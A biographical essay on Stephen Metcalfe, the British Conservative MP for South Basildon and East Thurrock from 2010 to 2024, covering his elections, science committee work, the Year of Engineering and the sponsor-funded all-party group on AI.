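# Stephen Metcalfe: from the printing business to Conservative MP and advocate for science and AI in Parliament

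## From a printing firm to Parliament, and defeat in 2024

Stephen Metcalfe (born 1966) is a British Conservative politician who was MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock, an Essex constituency on the north bank of the Thames, from 2010 to 2024. He came to Parliament from a printing business and never became a minister. Most of his work there concerned science and technology. He chaired the Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016 and 2017, founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) with the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones in 2017, and promoted engineering on the government's behalf in 2018. None of these posts gave him the power to make policy.

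### Metloc Printers

The firm was Metloc Printers, of Romford, on the eastern edge of London. According to *Metloc director elected but Teverson misses out*, published in the trade magazine PrintWeek the week after Metcalfe's election in May 2010, his mother founded it in 1967. By 2010 it had 30 staff on two sites, turned over £2 million a year and printed business cards, stationery, leaflets and reports. Metcalfe was its creative director. "Politics has always been in my blood, just as ink has," he told the magazine. He asked the next government for less regulation and no rise in National Insurance, the tax that employers and workers pay on wages.

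Accounts differ on whose business it was. On his own website, Stephen Metcalfe writes of many years in "his own design and printing business", while Basildon Conservatives' *Stephen Metcalfe MP has been reselected in South Basildon & East Thurrock* calls it the family's. The company's filings fit the local party's version better. The officers' list in Companies House's *Company Overview for METLOC PRINTERS LIMITED (01294885)* shows him as a director from some time before August 1991 until February 2011. Three other Metcalfes were on the board for all or part of that time, one of them as managing director. The list gives his occupation as "IT Director", not creative director, though in a firm of 30 people he may well have been both. He helped to run a company that his mother had started, so "his own" fits only loosely. The list does not show how many of the shares he held.

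He left Metloc's board nine months after entering Parliament. But when riots spread through English cities in August 2011, he spoke in the Commons as "someone whose business has been directly affected, although not disastrously" (Parallel Parliament, *67 Stephen Metcalfe debates involving the Cabinet Office*). He may have kept a stake, or still thought of the firm as his. Metloc's final accounts run to January 2016, and Companies House later showed it in liquidation. Parallel Parliament's *Stephen Metcalfe Financial Disclosures* lists no printing firm among the interests he declared between 2019 and 2024.

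### Local politics and the road to the seat

Before Parliament, Metcalfe was a councillor in Epping Forest, a district of Essex just outside London. By his own account, he was responsible for customer services and computing, then for waste management, until he gave this up in May 2007 to concentrate on the constituency he hoped to win. Counting his post at Metloc, he held two jobs involving computers before he reached the Commons, neither in research or engineering. History of Parliament's *Stephen Metcalfe* lists his education as secondary and his role from 2002 to 2006 as deputy chair of the Essex Area Conservatives.

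Metcalfe first ran for the Commons in 2005, in Ilford South in east London. The sitting Labour MP, Mike Gapes, beat him by 20,856 votes to 11,628, as UK Parliament's *2005 General Election* shows. Metcalfe came second with 27.2% of the vote.

Boundary changes gave Metcalfe a better prospect. The new seat of South Basildon and East Thurrock combined most of the old Basildon constituency with Pitsea and East Tilbury, from neighbouring seats, and its boundaries were more favourable to the Conservatives. The local party chose him by open primary, in which voters who are not party members can also take part. In *The Life of a Parliamentary Candidate!*, the first post on his campaign blog, Metcalfe (2007) dated the selection to "just over a year ago", which puts it in late 2006. He was therefore the candidate for more than three years before the general election.

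His opponent in 2010 was Angela Smith, Labour's MP for Basildon since 1997. City A.M.'s *Labour loses Basildon seat* describes her as "a close aide to Gordon Brown", the prime minister. Metcalfe won by 5,772 votes. Because the seat was new, UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of South Basildon and East Thurrock* counts the result as a notional gain from Labour, based on an estimate of how the same area had voted in 2005.

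He gave his first speech in the Commons on 22 July 2010, in a debate on academy schools. The part reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Stephen Metcalfe and Pat Glass* mostly describes his constituency. He called it a bellwether, a seat that tends to go to whichever party wins nationally, and recalled that one of the risings behind the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 began in the village of Fobbing. He said the new government was handing power back to citizens "before there is another revolution".

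UK Parliament's *Stephen Metcalfe Elections won* gives the figures for his four victories, and UK Parliament's *Stephen Metcalfe Elections contested* adds the defeat.

| General election | Votes | Share | Result | Runner-up, or winner in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19,624 | 43.9% | Won by 5,772 | Labour |
| 2015 | 19,788 | 43.4% | Won by 7,691 | UK Independence Party (UKIP) |
| 2017 | 26,811 | 56.9% | Won by 11,490 | Labour |
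| 2019 | 29,973 | 66.2% | Won by 19,922 | Labour |
| 2024 | 10,159 | 25.7% | Third, 2,019 behind | Reform UK |

Some accounts put the 2015 majority at 7,692. UKIP's candidate had 12,097 votes, which makes it 7,691.

### A loyal backbencher

Metcalfe was a backbencher for all fourteen years, meaning he held no post in the government or on the opposition front bench. Backbenchers can question ministers, speak and vote in debates, propose changes to bills and introduce bills of their own. They cannot direct a department or spend public money, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a backbencher who cares about a subject has to find other places to work on it.

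Metcalfe worked through select committees, all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) and government envoy roles. A select committee is an official cross-party committee of MPs that questions witnesses and publishes reports. Ministers owe it a formal written reply, called the government response, but they are free to reject all of its recommendations. An APPG is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest. It has less standing than a select committee and no official powers, and outside organisations often pay for its running. A government envoy is an MP whom ministers appoint to promote a campaign or a trade link, and the title brings no ministerial powers.

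He also voted reliably with his party. In September 2012 the website ConservativeHome listed him among 24 Conservative MPs who were still on the back benches and had never rebelled. That covers only his first two years, but many of his colleagues did rebel in that time, when the party was in coalition with the Liberal Democrats. Such loyalty gives an MP little to bargain with, because the whips can count on him anyway, but it probably doesn't hurt his chances when ministers are choosing envoys.

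In the 2016 referendum Metcalfe supported leaving the European Union, as did an estimated 73% of voters in his constituency, the fourth-highest share of any constituency in the country. David Cameron's government recommended staying in but left Conservative MPs free to campaign on either side.

### The Powers of Attorney Act 2023

Metcalfe took one bill of his own into law, on lasting powers of attorney. A lasting power of attorney is a legal document in which an adult in England or Wales (the donor) names one or more people (the attorneys) to make decisions if the donor loses the mental capacity to do so. One version covers health and welfare. The other covers property and money, and attorneys can use it while the donor still has capacity, if the donor agrees. Neither takes effect until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, registers it.

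Under the old system, people could fill in the form online, but they then had to print it and collect ink signatures from the donor, the attorneys, the witnesses and an independent person who confirmed that the donor understood the document and was under no pressure. Everyone had to sign in the right order, and a mistake could mean the form was returned. Fraud checks were also weak, since nobody had to prove their identity.

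The Act allowed for a fully digital application, kept an improved paper route for people who cannot or will not go online, and provided for identity checks. It let only the donor apply for registration, which attorneys could previously do as well, and expanded the range of people who can formally object. A separate clause let chartered legal executives, a branch of the legal profession, certify copies of a power of attorney, as solicitors already could.

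A bill from a backbencher is called a private member's bill, and most fail. Those with the best chance come through the ballot at the start of each session, in which 20 MPs win places and those near the top get priority on the few Fridays set aside for such bills. After a formal first reading, the Commons debates the bill's principle at second reading. A small committee then examines it line by line, the whole House considers further amendments and votes again, the Lords repeat the process, and the monarch gives Royal Assent. Opponents can block a bill on a Friday by talking until time runs out, so a bill that ministers dislike has very little chance.

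Ministers supported Metcalfe's bill. He introduced it through the ballot in 2022, a year after the Ministry of Justice had consulted on the same reform. The committee stage followed in early 2023, and TheyWorkForYou's *Stephen Metcalfe* dates his seat on the bill committee to 22 February. The bill received Royal Assent that September. The policy was so largely the government's that Metcalfe mainly contributed the ballot place and the work of steering the bill through. His role still mattered, because without a slot in the timetable the reform would have had to wait for a government bill with room for it.

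The law's main changes take effect only once further regulations and software are in place. In 2025 the Office of the Public Guardian was still building and testing the digital service, and the existing process remained in use.

His other bill lacked those advantages. In September 2023 he used the ten minute rule, which gives an MP a short speech in favour of a new bill but no guarantee of further debating time, to propose that every housing development of more than ten homes should have a defibrillator, the device used to restart a heart after cardiac arrest. Most cardiac arrests outside hospital happen at home. The bill fell when the parliamentary session ended the next month. In 2024 ministers made him trade envoy to Panama, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic, a few months before he lost his seat.

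### The defeat of 2024

Metcalfe ceased to be an MP on 30 May 2024, when the dissolution of Parliament ended every MP's membership of the Commons. TheyWorkForYou lists that as the day he left. He stood for re-election and lost on 4 July.

The result did not come until the following afternoon. Nub News' *Reform take fifth seat as East Thurrock count is finally completed* (2024) reported that overnight counting errors led to a recount, with fewer than 100 votes between the top two candidates. James McMurdock of Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, beat Labour's Jack Ferguson by 98 votes, 12,178 to 12,080, according to Thurrock Council's *Declaration of Result of Poll* (2024). Metcalfe came third with 10,159. The other candidates were the independents Neil Speight (1,928) and Steven Burnett (275), Elizabeth Grant of the Greens (1,718), Dave Thomas of the Liberal Democrats (1,071)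 and Simon Breedon of the Social Democratic Party (140).

The boundaries had changed again, so the 2024 result is fairly compared with an estimate of the 2019 vote in the new area. On that basis, UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of South Basildon and East Thurrock* shows the Conservative share falling by 39.8 percentage points. The party's vote fell from about 29,300 to 10,159. Labour gained only about 1,500 votes, so a swing to Labour explains little of the Conservative loss.

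Much of the rest was national. Reform was polling at 13% when the government called the election, and Farage then returned as its leader on 3 June (Heath, 2024, *The 2024 General Election and the Rise of Reform UK*). The party won 14.3% of the vote nationally but only five seats, including this one. Ipsos estimates in *No easy answers* that 26% of people who had voted Conservative in 2019 did not vote in 2024. Of those who did, 53% stayed with the party, 24% went to Reform and 12% to Labour.

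If the roughly 29,300 earlier Conservative voters in Metcalfe's seat had followed those national rates, about 11,500 would have voted for him, slightly more than he received. This estimate is rough because it ignores people who died, moved or came of age between the elections, but it suggests that the party's national collapse would have reduced almost any Conservative candidate here to a similar total. The national rates do not explain the size of Reform's vote. At those rates, only about 5,200 former Conservatives would have switched to Reform, but McMurdock received more than twice that many votes.

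The most likely reason for Metcalfe's defeat is that the constituency was strongly pro-Leave. Royal Holloway's *Rise of Reform UK* found that all five seats Reform won were among the most pro-Leave in the 2016 referendum. UKIP, which Farage had also led, took 26.5% here in 2015. Two years later its share fell by almost 20 points while Metcalfe's rose by 13.5, so his big majorities probably depended partly on former UKIP voters, who could back a Farage party again. This explains only part of Reform's support, because the same research found that many Reform voters had not been UKIP voters. Metcalfe had also supported Leave, but that did not keep enough voters for him to hold the seat.

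## Chairing the Science Committee and promoting engineering, 2010 to 2019

Metcalfe did most of his official work on science through the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which can question any department whose policies touch on science. He served on it for three spells in this period, each ended by a general election. According to TheyWorkForYou, he was an ordinary member from 12 July 2010 to 30 March 2015, chair from 19 October 2016 to 3 May 2017, and an ordinary member again from 11 September 2017 to 6 November 2019.

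Some accounts confuse his time as a committee member with his time as chair. Research Professional News' *Lamb, Reeves and Morgan to lead select committees* (2017) credits him with six years as chair, but he held the post for only six and a half months. He returned as a member in October 2022, in time for the committee's inquiry into the governance of AI.

In *Stephen Metcalfe MP*, an interview with Tom Ireland for the magazine The Biologist, he said he joined because he had realised that Parliament would not give him the daily sense of achievement he used to get from "creating a quality product in the printing business".

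### How he became chair

Reforms in 2010 gave MPs the right to elect most select committee chairs. Freeguard and White explain in *Meet the new select committee chairs* that the parties divide the posts in proportion to their election results. Only MPs from the party that holds a post can stand for it, but the whole House votes.

The Science Committee's chair, which was reserved for a Conservative, fell vacant in July 2016 when Nicola Blackwood became a health minister. Each candidate needed the signatures of 15 MPs from their own party. UK Parliament's *Final list of candidates for October 2016 select committee elections* (2016) lists five candidates: Metcalfe, Victoria Borwick, Derek Thomas, Matt Warman and Dan Poulter, a former minister. Borwick, Thomas and Warman already sat on the committee. Metcalfe was no longer a member but had served on it for nearly five years. He had also run for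 the chair in 2015 and was chairing the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, which links MPs with scientists, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Select Committee Chairs announced* (2016).

MPs voted by secret ballot on 19 October using the alternative vote, ranking the candidates in order of preference. In each round, the candidate in last place dropped out and those votes passed to the next choice on each paper. Metcalfe beat Poulter in the fourth round by 241 votes to 197, as The Irish News' *Benn beats pro-Leave Hoey to chair Brexit watchdog* (2016) reported. MPs handed in 546 ballot papers across the four contests held that day, so about a hundred either ranked neither finalist or left this contest blank.

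He tried for the post once more, in January 2020, and lost to Greg Clark, a former business secretary and science minister.

### What a chair can do

Metcalfe told Ireland that the committee announces a subject and calls for written evidence, which its clerks sift before the MPs question witnesses. Once the committee publishes its report, the government has 60 days to respond, and the committee can challenge the response.

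In practice, responses were published after the deadline. The committee published the government's response to its Brexit report after 94 days, to its robotics and AI report after 96 days, and to its algorithms report after 110 days. The response on science skills took five months, though an election came in between.

A chair has the most influence over the choice of subject. Metcalfe chose some subjects in response to events, such as the government's new industrial strategy, and others at members' suggestion. He also introduced My Science Inquiry, which invited anyone to propose a topic in 200 words or a one-minute video, and the algorithms inquiry began with one of these proposals.

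### Brexit, technology transfer and science skills

The committee had nearly finished its Brexit inquiry when Metcalfe became chair. The inquiry had opened on 28 June 2016, five days after the referendum, and had received more than 270 written submissions by September. He chaired it for the last four weeks, and the report came out on 18 November.

Much of the evidence concerned joint research with European partners. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Leaving the EU* (2016) records that the University of Liverpool knew of five cases in which partners had pressed its researchers into giving up the lead role in a bid for EU money. The campaign group Scientists for EU had collected 40 examples of disruption. Jo Johnson, the science minister, told the MPs that he had seen no "really significant concrete evidence of discrimination", but accepted that it would be hard to detect,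 since researchers might never hear about a project that left them out.

The committee asked ministers to promise immediately that EU researchers already working in Britain would be exempt from any new immigration controls. It also wanted higher spending on science as a share of the economy and a chief scientific adviser for the new Department for Exiting the European Union.

Metcalfe had campaigned for Leave, which put him at odds with most scientists. He told Ireland that the referendum "wasn't about science" and that he would defend the free movement of scientists. The government set aside time for a Commons debate on science and Brexit on 19 December, and Parallel Parliament's *Exiting the EU* (2016) shows him presenting the report there. By his own account, each time he asked ministers about EU researchers he got "warm words" but no firm assurance. Robin Walker, a minister in the new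 department, wrote to the committee about the scientific adviser on 3 February 2017, and the full response followed on 20 February.

On 13 March 2017 the committee published a report on technology transfer, the process of turning university research into products, usually by licensing a patent or starting a company. It wanted the technology transfer offices that most universities have to share what worked, with help from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body the government was setting up. But it put much of the problem down to weak demand. Metcalfe said British business still spent too little on research by international standards and called progress "disappointing", in a comment reproduced by PraxisUnico, an association for people who work in technology transfer. Ministers replied that they had already commissioned research, due that autumn, into university spin-out companies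 and licensing.

The third report, on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) skills in the industrial strategy, came out on 12 April 2017, three weeks before the dissolution of Parliament ended his time as chair. Britain had many local schemes to interest children in these subjects, and the committee wanted to know which worked. It recommended that the government review the schemes described in evidence to its inquiry, then work with scientific and professional bodies to identify and expand the best.

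The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Industrial Strategy* (2017) contains the government response to this and the other recommendations. Ministers agreed that schools needed good schemes and strong evidence about their effects, but did not agree to carry out the review. They suggested that the organisations running the schemes "may wish to approach" the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, and promised to ensure that government-funded schemes were properly monitored.

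The committee and ministers were closer on funding. The committee wanted public and private research spending to reach 3% of national income, and ministers set a goal of 2.4% within ten years and 3% in the longer term. Several other bodies had also called for 3%, so the committee's own influence is hard to isolate. It received the government's response on 11 September 2017, the day Metcalfe rejoined as an ordinary member. Norman Lamb, a Liberal Democrat, was by then the chair.

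### The report on robotics and AI

The committee's first major report on AI appeared on 12 October 2016, a week before Metcalfe's election as chair. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, presented it. Metcalfe had no part in writing the report, but he dealt with the reply to it as chair.

The inquiry began because ministers could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy when the committee asked for one. They had named robotics and autonomous systems as one of "eight great technologies" in 2013 and promised a leadership council for the field in March 2015, but it did not yet exist. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) called for that council, a national robotics strategy and the overdue Digital Strategy, with a plan for teaching digital skills.

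The committee's most ambitious request was for a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI, advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit it, and encourage public debate. The committee also wanted ways to check that AI systems worked as intended, explained their decisions and had no hidden bias.

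The government published its response on 16 January 2017. Ministers said of the commission that the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, were already working on the question. In a statement from the two co-chairs of the academies' project, the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's promise to draw on expertise. The academies' findings, published in June, set out principles for handling data but, as the committee later complained, did not deal with algorithms more generally.

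Metcalfe called the report "quite influential" in his interview with Ireland, and gave the proposed standing commission on AI ethics as an example. That was generous, since ministers did not create it, although in November 2017 they announced something similar, a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise them on the safe and ethical use of data and AI. They also announced an AI Council and an Office for AI. The committee had been asking for a data ethics body since early 2016, before Metcalfe was chair, and the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, was planning one of its own. The MPs probably helped to keep the idea under discussion, but Metcalfe can take little of the credit for that.

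### The algorithms inquiry

He was more involved in the next AI inquiry. My Science Inquiry drew more than 70 ideas, and nine people pitched theirs to the committee in person. One was Stephanie Mathisen of Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the proper use of evidence. She argued that algorithms had replaced people in many decisions that affect lives, with little debate, and that the public needed to be able to understand and challenge the results.

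The committee chose her topic and opened the inquiry in February 2017. Two other pitches went forward, one on hydrogen and fuel cells and one on how long scientists may keep human embryos for research. In PublicTechnology's *MPs to investigate the use of algorithms in decision-making*, Metcalfe says that algorithms are centuries old but fast computers have given them many new uses, which raises the question of "the right safeguards and oversight".

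The election stopped the inquiry within months, because select committees cease work when Parliament is dissolved. A new committee does not have to continue its predecessor's work, but Lamb's committee chose to. It added 31 written submissions to the 47 it had inherited, heard 21 witnesses and agreed its report on 15 May 2018. The minutes in UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) list Metcalfe among the nine MPs present and record no dissent.

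The committee's main worry was machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in past data. If the data are incomplete or unrepresentative, the program can discriminate, for example by race or sex in recruitment. The people affected may be unable to find out why, because many such systems are black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can read or explain. The MPs wanted the government, as a rule, to publish an explanation of how any algorithm that affected people's rights or liberties worked.

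They also found a gap in the GDPR, the new European data protection law. The law let people opt out of most fully automated decisions, but an organisation might avoid that rule by having an employee rubber-stamp the algorithm's output.

Ministers replied on 10 September 2018. The table pairs some of the requests, as UK Parliament lists them, with the answers reported in Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* and UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs' call for algorithm list*.

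| What the committee asked for | What ministers answered |
|---|---|
| Keep opening public datasets to people who develop algorithms | Accepted |
| Make safeguards against bias a critical part of the new Centre's work | Largely accepted, with fairness and bias among six proposed themes |
| Publish a list of central government algorithms with significant effects | No commitment either way; officials "encouraged" to be open |
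| Name a minister to oversee government algorithms | No commitment |
| Consider a way for people to challenge algorithmic decisions and seek redress | No new legal right; the Centre would keep existing rules under review |
| Order an expert review of how government buys algorithms | Apparently rejected |
| Have the Centre assess tools for auditing algorithms straight away | Not accepted as its first task |

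Ministers agreed most readily to requests that gave the work to the new Centre or matched existing policy, and avoided most of those that would have bound government departments. The Centre, an official adviser, later backed much of what the MPs had asked for on openness in 2018. In a review of bias, it urged the government to make public bodies disclose more about algorithms used in "life-affecting" decisions, Computer Weekly reported.

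### The Year of Engineering

In November 2017 ministers made Metcalfe Government Envoy for the Year of Engineering, a national campaign led by the Department for Transport that ran through 2018. He kept his seat on the Science Committee, so he was promoting a government campaign while helping to scrutinise government science policy.

Ministers said the campaign was needed because Britain was producing an estimated 20,000 too few engineering graduates each year and its engineering workforce was 91% male and 94% white. Chris Grayling, the transport secretary, said the shortage was damaging growth at a time of heavy investment in infrastructure. The campaign aimed to show children aged 7 to 16, their parents and their teachers what engineers do, mainly through direct experiences such as solving a practical problem or meeting an engineer.

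The envoy's job was to advise the campaign and to work with industry and government on the skills gap, according to the Engineering Council's *New Government Envoy for the Year of Engineering announced* (2017). Other organisations delivered most of the activities. The UK Space Agency put £210,000 into seven education projects, including one in which students analysed satellite data on the poles. Shell invested £1 million in a schools programme about energy. Metcalfe had no ministerial powers, so he could only encourage such organisations to take part. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body for engineers, has made him an honorary fellow.

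### Did the campaign work?

The campaign met its target for activity, though the published totals differ widely. The Engineer's *What did the 2018 Year of Engineering achieve?* gives the campaign's own figures of more than 1,400 partners and more than one million direct experiences. A minister later put the total at over five million, against a target of one million, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. Late returns from partners or a looser definition of an experience might explain the difference.

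Both figures count experiences, not children, so a child who went to three events could be counted three times. As an example of how the total grew, the Science Museum's *Celebrating the Year of Engineering* reports that the museum group counted 135,000 engineering-related interactions with young people, which it called 13% of the campaign's overall target.

Six months in, surveys found that the share of 7 to 11-year-olds who would consider a career in engineering had risen by 36%, and the share of 11 to 16-year-olds by 9%. For younger girls, The Engineer reported a 56% rise, while the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Did the 2018 Year of Engineering succeed?* reported that the share had more than doubled, to 53%. If both refer to the same survey, one of these figures is wrong.

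The minister's later figures, which look more impressive, cover only young people who were aware of the campaign. Among them, the desirability of engineering careers rose by 35 percentage points for 7 to 11-year-olds and by 14 points for 11 to 16-year-olds. Children who already liked engineering were probably more likely to notice and remember the campaign, which would inflate the result even if it had changed nobody's mind. A better test would have compared similar children who did and did not take part, and followed both groups to their choice of school subjects, but the published results do neither.

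IMechE itself judged that it "may be too soon to tell", though the signs were encouraging. In evidence to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, EngineeringUK, a charity that promotes engineering careers, asked the government to explain how it would capture the value of the campaign, and said that such activities needed better evaluation. Metcalfe's committee had made much the same point about STEM schemes in April 2017.

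In one later survey, reported in the Engineering Council's *More young people would consider a career in engineering* (2020), 45% of those aged 16 to 19 said they would consider an engineering career, up from 37% in 2016. However, most of that group were older than the campaign's audience, and the rise is measured from two years before the campaign began, so other causes could account for some or all of it.

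The share of women in engineering is no better as a test so far. Even the starting point depends on who counts as an engineer, since the government's figure implied that 9% of the workforce were women, while IMechE put it at 12%. A bigger problem is that too little time has passed. The youngest children in the campaign's audience were 7 in 2018 and are still at school in 2026, aged about 15. The oldest are about 24. Only the oldest few year groups could have finished an engineering degree, so any change in the workforce by now must have come almost entirely from people outside that audience.

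## The all-party group on AI: how it was founded, funded and run

Metcalfe chaired the Science Committee for six and a half months but co-chaired APPG AI for more than seven years, from its registration in March 2017 until Parliament was dissolved in May 2024. He therefore did much of his work on AI through a body that could not demand an answer from a minister.

Metcalfe told the Science Committee that he had started the group in 2016, but in *Driving Science & Technology*, a page on his website, he writes that he and "my friend Lord Clement-Jones" created it in 2017. Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* describes a general meeting in 2016 and a formal start in January 2017. The official register of groups, as copied in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, shows outside support from 23 January 2017 and a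 first registration on 29 March. The founders evidently agreed on the idea in 2016 and had the group running the next year. Metcalfe writes that they wanted parliamentarians to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and risks, and jobs were among his own worries.

### Who runs it

An APPG's officers are the MPs and peers responsible for it. The first officers of APPG AI included Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party members, two crossbench peers and the Bishop of Oxford. Metcalfe was co-chair and registered contact, the MP who is accountable for a group's compliance with the rules.

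Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank whose chief executive is Professor Birgitte Andersen, has been the group's secretariat since 2017 and does most of the daily work. Its staff organise and write up the meetings, do what the group calls "advocacy and outreach", and manage relations with participating organisations. The group's publications describe the centre as "appointed by the UK Parliament", which overstates its status. King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups*, a guide for researchers, explains that APPGs are not official parliamentary bodies.

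The group also has an advisory board, which had 19 members in February 2024, mostly from technology companies, law firms, consultancies and universities. The board meets four times a year to review the programme and help the officers shape the group's strategy. The group's brochures do not describe a public call for evidence like those issued by select committees, so the officers and secretariat appear to choose the topics and speakers, with advice from the board.

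The group plans at least six evidence meetings a year, all in Parliament. An MP or peer chairs each meeting, a few invited speakers make short statements, and the parliamentarians and other guests ask questions. The secretariat then publishes a written report, often with video. The group also holds receptions, typically for about 200 people and often on the terrace of the Houses of Parliament. By Metcalfe's count, the group had heard from more than 140 experts by July 2019, or nearly five a month.

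### Who pays

Outside organisations pay Big Innovation Centre to run the group. The register lists this as a benefit in kind, meaning the group receives the centre's services, not cash. The table combines Parallel Parliament's copy of the register, which names the payers but not the amounts, with later entries from *APPG Register Changes* (2026). mySociety, the charity behind TheyWorkForYou, uses the latter to track changes to the official record.

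| Period | Organisations named as paying | Registered value |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC | Not shown |
| January 2020 to January 2021 | Thirteen, including Microsoft, Oracle, Blue Prism, Deloitte and PwC | Not shown |
| January 2021 to January 2023 | British Standards Institution (BSI), Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC | Not shown |
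| January 2023 to January 2025 | BSI, Brunel University, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC | Not shown |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | Nineteen, including BT, Capgemini, Cognizant, Santander and Duolingo | £90,001 to £91,500 |
| January to October 2026 | None; only Big Innovation Centre appears | £49,501 to £51,000 |

The 2026 figure, from a later edition of mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026), covers about nine months. At the same rate, a full year would total roughly £68,000, a quarter less than in 2024–25. The 19 payers in 2024–25 paid an average of about £4,800 each.

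Microsoft and Oracle, which sell AI products, have funded the group, but its most consistent funders have been firms that advise on such products. Deloitte and the law firm CMS appear in every list that names any funders, counting Olswang, which merged into CMS in 2017.

### The meeting of 26 February 2024

Twenty days before this meeting, the government had published its response to the consultation on its AI white paper, a statement of planned policy. Ministers wanted existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, to apply common principles in their own fields, and did not want a general AI law. Saqib Bhatti, the junior minister for technology and the digital economy, came to Committee Room 8 to defend this approach at the meeting, which Metcalfe chaired. Bhatti had volunteered when he ran into Metcalfe.

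The record is APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), a tidied version that the secretariat calls a "creative transcript". It is not entirely reliable, since in places it has Bhatti describing himself as Secretary of State, a much more senior post than his own. It is probably a fair guide to the arguments but not to anyone's exact words.

Bhatti began with the government's plans. Regulators would get £10 million to improve their understanding of AI and had until the end of April to publish their approaches. A central team would keep a register of risks that affected multiple sectors. Developers of the most capable models were voluntarily letting the government's AI Safety Institute test those models. He accepted that binding rules would come at some point.

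Zoe Webster, BT's director of AI, welcomed much of this but wanted more help for companies that build services on other firms' models. After the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and Air Canada's gave out the wrong policy, many businesses kept AI for internal use, where mistakes stay hidden. Webster was shocked by how little suppliers could tell BT about the systems they were selling. She asked for mandatory reporting by developers, a shared system for reporting incidents, and advice for small buyers. She also wanted the promises AI companies had made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to be legally binding.

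Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant, an IT services company, doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep up with firms able to outspend them. He mainly asked the government to lead by working with private companies to use more AI in public services, which is the sort of work Cognizant sells.

In reply, Bhatti talked about standards, skills funding of over £200 million and a scheme for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms, which the Science Committee had wanted in some form since 2018. He did not agree to mandatory reporting. Clement-Jones then asked how voluntary standards could work when regulators could not enforce them. Bhatti answered that binding measures would be right eventually, but that introducing them now might derail innovation.

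Metcalfe asked about deception, especially at elections. He argued that people who mean harm will ignore any regulation, and that the public may not realise how fast things are changing. He asked whether some kind of body should act as "a buffer and filter", checking that information was what it appeared to be. Bhatti said he had to be careful because sensitive talks were under way. He said that social media companies could act without waiting for a law, and that the public needed educating. He admitted that he had given his details that morning to someone who rang about car insurance, without checking who it was. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a new body.

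Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what eventual regulation of the most powerful models would look like. Bhatti referred him to the published response and warned that if developers stopped cooperating, the government would "not stand idly by". David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London wanted firm requirements on transparency and accountability ahead of the other principles, and complained that debate had narrowed to safety. Bhatti would not rank the principles. Dean Russell, a Conservative MP, asked about copyright and about liability for crimes committed with AI. Bhatti confirmed that talks on a voluntary copyright code had failed, but said little else in reply.

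The group got a minister to take informed questions on a range of subjects that evening, but the transcript records no new commitment from him.

### Access for sponsors

Critics of APPGs object that companies can get regular, respectable access to legislators by paying for a group. In 2022 the Commons Committee on Standards warned that outside interests, including hostile foreign states, could use the groups to gain improper influence. In *Artificial intelligence, artificial support*, an article for the left-wing Morning Star, Hughes made the same complaint about a separate scheme, funded by Google, in which six MPs accepted hospitality at a country house to learn about scrutinising AI.

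Organisations that take part in APPG AI tend to be ones that pay for it. Of the 19 organisations with seats on its advisory board in February 2024, 17 were on the list of payers that began that October. All six outside speakers in the transcript of Metcalfe's meeting with Bhatti sat on the board, and all six employers were on that later list, though only BSI and EY were registered as paying at the time. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2026) describes a meeting with the Information Commissioner in June 2025, after Metcalfe had left. Three of the four witnesses came from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander, all current payers, and the fourth worked for North Yorkshire Council.

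The secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, advertises this access on its website, offering participants "a unique opportunity to impact" markets and the "social, political, and regulatory landscape". An earlier membership flyer from APPG AI (2023) offered a similar opportunity and a network that included politicians.

The defence is that MPs need expertise, that Parliament gives APPGs no budget to find it, and that the sponsors' names are on a public register. Big Innovation Centre says it has always followed the rules on lobbying and transparency, and it publishes the meeting reports. The sponsors' requests in February 2024 also complicate the charge. BT wanted tougher rules for AI developers rather than deregulation, although those rules would have suited it as a customer. The evidence shows that paying organisations got access to meetings far more easily than others probably could, but not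 that they changed a minister's mind.

The Commons tightened the rules in July 2023. Each group could have only four officers, no MP could be an officer of more than six groups, and foreign governments could no longer pay for a secretariat. Most of the changes took effect that October, and groups had until 31 March 2024 to comply. Fifteen of APPG AI's officers stepped down on 13 December 2023, and Russell and Labour's Dawn Butler joined the two co-chairs in January. Two of the fifteen, Mark Hendrick and Justin Madders, were later listed in the group's own papers as "honorary officers".

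Companies may still fund secretariats under the new rules, but the 2026 entry for APPG AI does not show who, if anyone, pays Big Innovation Centre. Earlier entries did, except those between mid-2017 and the end of 2019.

### Did it change any law or policy?

No Act or government decision can be confidently traced to the AI group, though other APPGs have had a clearer influence. King's College London credits the APPG on British Muslims with a widely adopted definition of Islamophobia, and the APPG on youth affairs with a report that led to a Commons debate at which ministers announced bursaries for youth work students.

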